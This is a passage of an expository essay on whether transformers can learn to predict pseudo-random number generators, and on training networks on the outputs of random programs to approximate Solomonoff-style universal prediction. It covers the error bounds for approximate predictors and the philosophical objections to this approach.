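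Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict such sequences. They held back some values of $a$ and $c$ for testing, so that the network had to work out the rule from the numbers it was given. For $m=2048$, they used 100,000 training sequences, and the smallest possible network was enough, with one layer and one attention head, the part of a transformer that collects information from earlier positions.

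The network's accuracy rose in steps, at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The researchers found that the head gave most weight to the number $2^k$ places back, for the largest $k$ that fit within the record. That number has the same last $k$ binary digits as the one to be predicted, so the network can copy them. Weaker signals from other positions helped it predict the remaining digits. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest signal, the network still copied the low digits correctly but could no longer predict the high ones.

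A two-layer network learned sequences with modulus $m=2^{32}$, reaching 100 per cent accuracy on multipliers and increments it had not seen. The data it needed grew only as about the fourth root of $m$, so a modulus sixteen times as large required about twice as many numbers.

The task was harder when the modulus was also unknown. Networks with fewer than three layers did badly. A six-layer network trained on 32,768 moduli could handle new ones up to $2^{16}$, although the reported measure there is the data needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy. In a smaller network, one head used the largest number so far as an estimate of the modulus, $m$. When the researchers replaced that head's output with its output for a sequence whose modulus was 1,024, the network's predictions often fell below 1,024. They could not fully explain how the network computed the higher digits in these cases.

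These networks found a rule that works for new sequences, but not the most efficient one. An observer who knows $m=16$ and sees 1, 8, 11 can subtract successive numbers to get $3=7a\bmod 16$, which gives $a=5$ and then $c=3$. The same method works with three numbers for every test sequence whose modulus was a power of two, however large. The networks also needed many training sequences from the same family before they could predict a new one.

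*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that simulates a linear congruential generator, and it gives a construction for another common generator, the Mersenne Twister. These constructions prove that a transformer can carry out the calculations, but they don't show that training would find the right weights or that the network could infer a hidden seed.

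Permuted congruential generators add a scrambling step. PCG-64, which the programming library NumPy uses, runs a linear generator internally but rearranges the bits of each state before outputting a number. The low digits no longer repeat visibly in the output, so a network can't simply copy them from an earlier position. Tao and colleagues tested unscrambled generators, so we can't assume their results hold for permuted ones. Neither kind is designed to be cryptographically secure. Passing statistical tests doesn't show that a generator is secure, since a linear generator with 88 bits of internal state can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of randomness tests.

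### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed going from one family of generators to programs in general. A universal machine runs random programs of limited length and running time, and a neural network learns to predict their outputs. As Li and Teng explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the hope is that the network approaches universal prediction as the limits are relaxed and the network and its training data grow. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), Tim Genewein and colleagues describe the same kind of training as learning to compress. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) includes work by Bloem (2025) among these attempts to build prediction into a network by training it on many tasks.

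Adjusting such a network's weights to reduce its log loss on the next symbol leads it to predict like a Bayesian mixture, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Suppose the training data contain 32 sequences, of which sixteen consist only of 1s and sixteen are typical coin tosses. All sixteen sequences of 1s begin 111, and so do two of the coin-toss sequences, one of which continues with another 1. So 17 of the 18 sequences that begin 111 have a 1 next, and the network minimises its log loss by giving that 1 a probability of 17/18. A mixture with equal weights on "only 1s" and the fair coin gives the same probability.

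The general proof takes one line. If we draw a source according to the weights $w$ and then draw a sequence from that source, the sequence follows the mixture $\xi$. For any predictor $\rho$, the expected log loss on $n$ symbols is

$$\mathbf E_{x\sim\xi}\bigl[-\log_2\rho(x)\bigr]=H_n(\xi)+D_n(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture, which is $\xi$'s own average loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, which is zero only if $\rho$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$ on every record that can occur. A network that reached the minimum would therefore predict like the mixture. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new box only through the record it reads.

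Limiting program length and running time makes the mixture computable, so a box of Putnam's kind defeats it. Pseudorandom sources are a more immediate problem, because they keep a fast network from matching even this limited mixture. Suppose the training programs include one, with weight $2^{-20}$, that draws a 128-bit seed and prints a million bits from a secure generator. The mixture loses at most about 150 bits on the program's output, but the network loses nearly a million. This source alone adds about 0.95 bits to the divergence. More training can't remove that gap unless the network has enough computing time to break the generator.

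### A small average gap and a large error

Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives when a predictor only comes close to the mixture. Let $\eta$ be a limit on the divergence $D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$ over the whole record. For a source $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, they prove that the sum of expected squared errors, counting both symbols, satisfies

$$S(\mu,\rho)\ \le\ 1.10\left(\log_2\frac1{w_\mu}+\frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

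With weights of about $2^{-K}$, the right side is of the order of $K+\eta\,2^K$. For a source with $K=20$, the bound for the exact mixture is about 14. If $\eta=0.01$, the second term is $0.01\times2^{20}$, or about 10,500, and the total is about 11,500.

They also show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose the mixture gives the first part of a deterministic box's output a probability of $2^{-20}$. Let $\rho$ copy the mixture everywhere, except that after this beginning it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for the next 10,485 turns of the box's output. Each change adds at most one bit to the divergence when the beginning occurs, which under the mixture happens about once in a million records, so the total divergence is at most 0.01 bits. But this box always produces that beginning, and each of the changed forecasts then adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

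The theorem shows that infinitely many computable boxes have beginnings rare enough for this construction's error to reach the order of the upper bound. It doesn't show that training tends to produce such predictors, but the training loss can't reveal the damage, because training hardly ever tests the network on those records. Suwandi adds that considering only computable predictors doesn't help, because for each of these boxes some computable predictor has an error of the same order over a suitable finite record.

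The result is far better on average. If we average over sources using the training weights, the sum of squared errors exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most $\eta\ln2$, or 0.007 in the example. The bad box has a weight of about one in a million, so its extra error of 5,240 adds only 0.005 to the average. Li and Teng suggest this helps explain how learned predictors can do well on benchmarks, which usually average over many tasks, and still fail badly on rare tasks.

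The value of 0.01 is very optimistic, since $\eta$ covers the entire record. A network that loses only 0.01 bits more than the mixture on each symbol has $\eta=10$ after 1,000 symbols. For a source with $K=20$, the bound would then be about 11 million, which is uninformative because the squared errors on 1,000 symbols can't add up to more than 2,000. Suwandi also points out that a low loss on other text doesn't show that a network is close to the mixture.

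Another theorem covers tests whose sources have different weights from those in training. If no source is more than $C$ times as common in the test as in training, the average extra error is of order $\log_2 C+C\eta$. We can therefore limit the extra error on a rare but important family of sources by raising its share of the training sequences. If that share is raised to one per cent, $C$ is 100 for a test on that family alone, however rare the family was before. With $\eta=0.01$, the two terms are about 6.6 and 1.

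A network trained on limited data might also give probability zero to something that can occur but never appeared in training, and a single such event makes its expected log loss infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the distance to the mixture in squared errors. The part of the error due to limited data then shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate depends on the mixture and the length of the records, so the result doesn't give the number of sequences a particular network needs. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they say they checked and revised. The construction with the rare beginning is simple enough to verify by hand.

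Errors can become more common when a predictor guides actions. Suwandi considers an agent trained on records in which one action was rare. If the agent takes that action $\kappa$ times as often as the training policy did, the error on a rare source can be of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$. An agent that plans with the network may well choose rare actions more often, because a wrong forecast can make them look better than they are.

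### Does approximating M give any guidance?

Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M on some machine, so the label is almost uninformative. This objection covers trained networks too, and he applies it to a study by Mingard and colleagues (2025). They chose a network's weights at random and looked at which Boolean functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often, with probabilities that roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is an estimate of complexity based on a common compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting and possibly significant. But he sees little use in treating the compression algorithm as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity, since every predictor favors sequences that are simple according to some code. The important questions are which code a network favors and for what data that preference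 is appropriate.

A defender of the program-training experiments can reply that the experimenters choose the machine and the limits first, so there is one definite mixture to approximate. A network's distance from that mixture is its extra log loss compared with the mixture, which experimenters can at least estimate when the limits are small enough to calculate the mixture. Designing a machine afterwards to fit the network doesn't count as success. In this setting, the claim that a network approximates the mixture isn't empty, because it can be false.

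This answers the charge of meaninglessness but doesn't explain why anyone should want that particular mixture. Li and Teng's theorem on changed weights shows how much the choice can matter. If two machines' complexities for the same source differ by at most $c$ bits, a network trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's has an average extra error of order $c+4^c\eta$. For $c=10$ and $\eta=0.01$, the second term is about 10,000. The usual defence of an arbitrary machine is that the constant doesn't depend on the length of the record. That is true here too, but the constant grows exponentially with the length of the translator.

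The experiments therefore make sense as tests of the assumption that the boxes people care about have short, fast programs on the chosen machine. If that is true, training on random programs should help with real data, and the theorem on changed weights gives a reason to expect it. If it is false, the machine's universality won't help the network. Sterkenburg's advice to examine each method's assumptions applies here, and the experiments could provide evidence about when this one holds. But even with the right machine, a fast network could not predict a secure generator, whose program may be short and fast on every machine anyone would choose.
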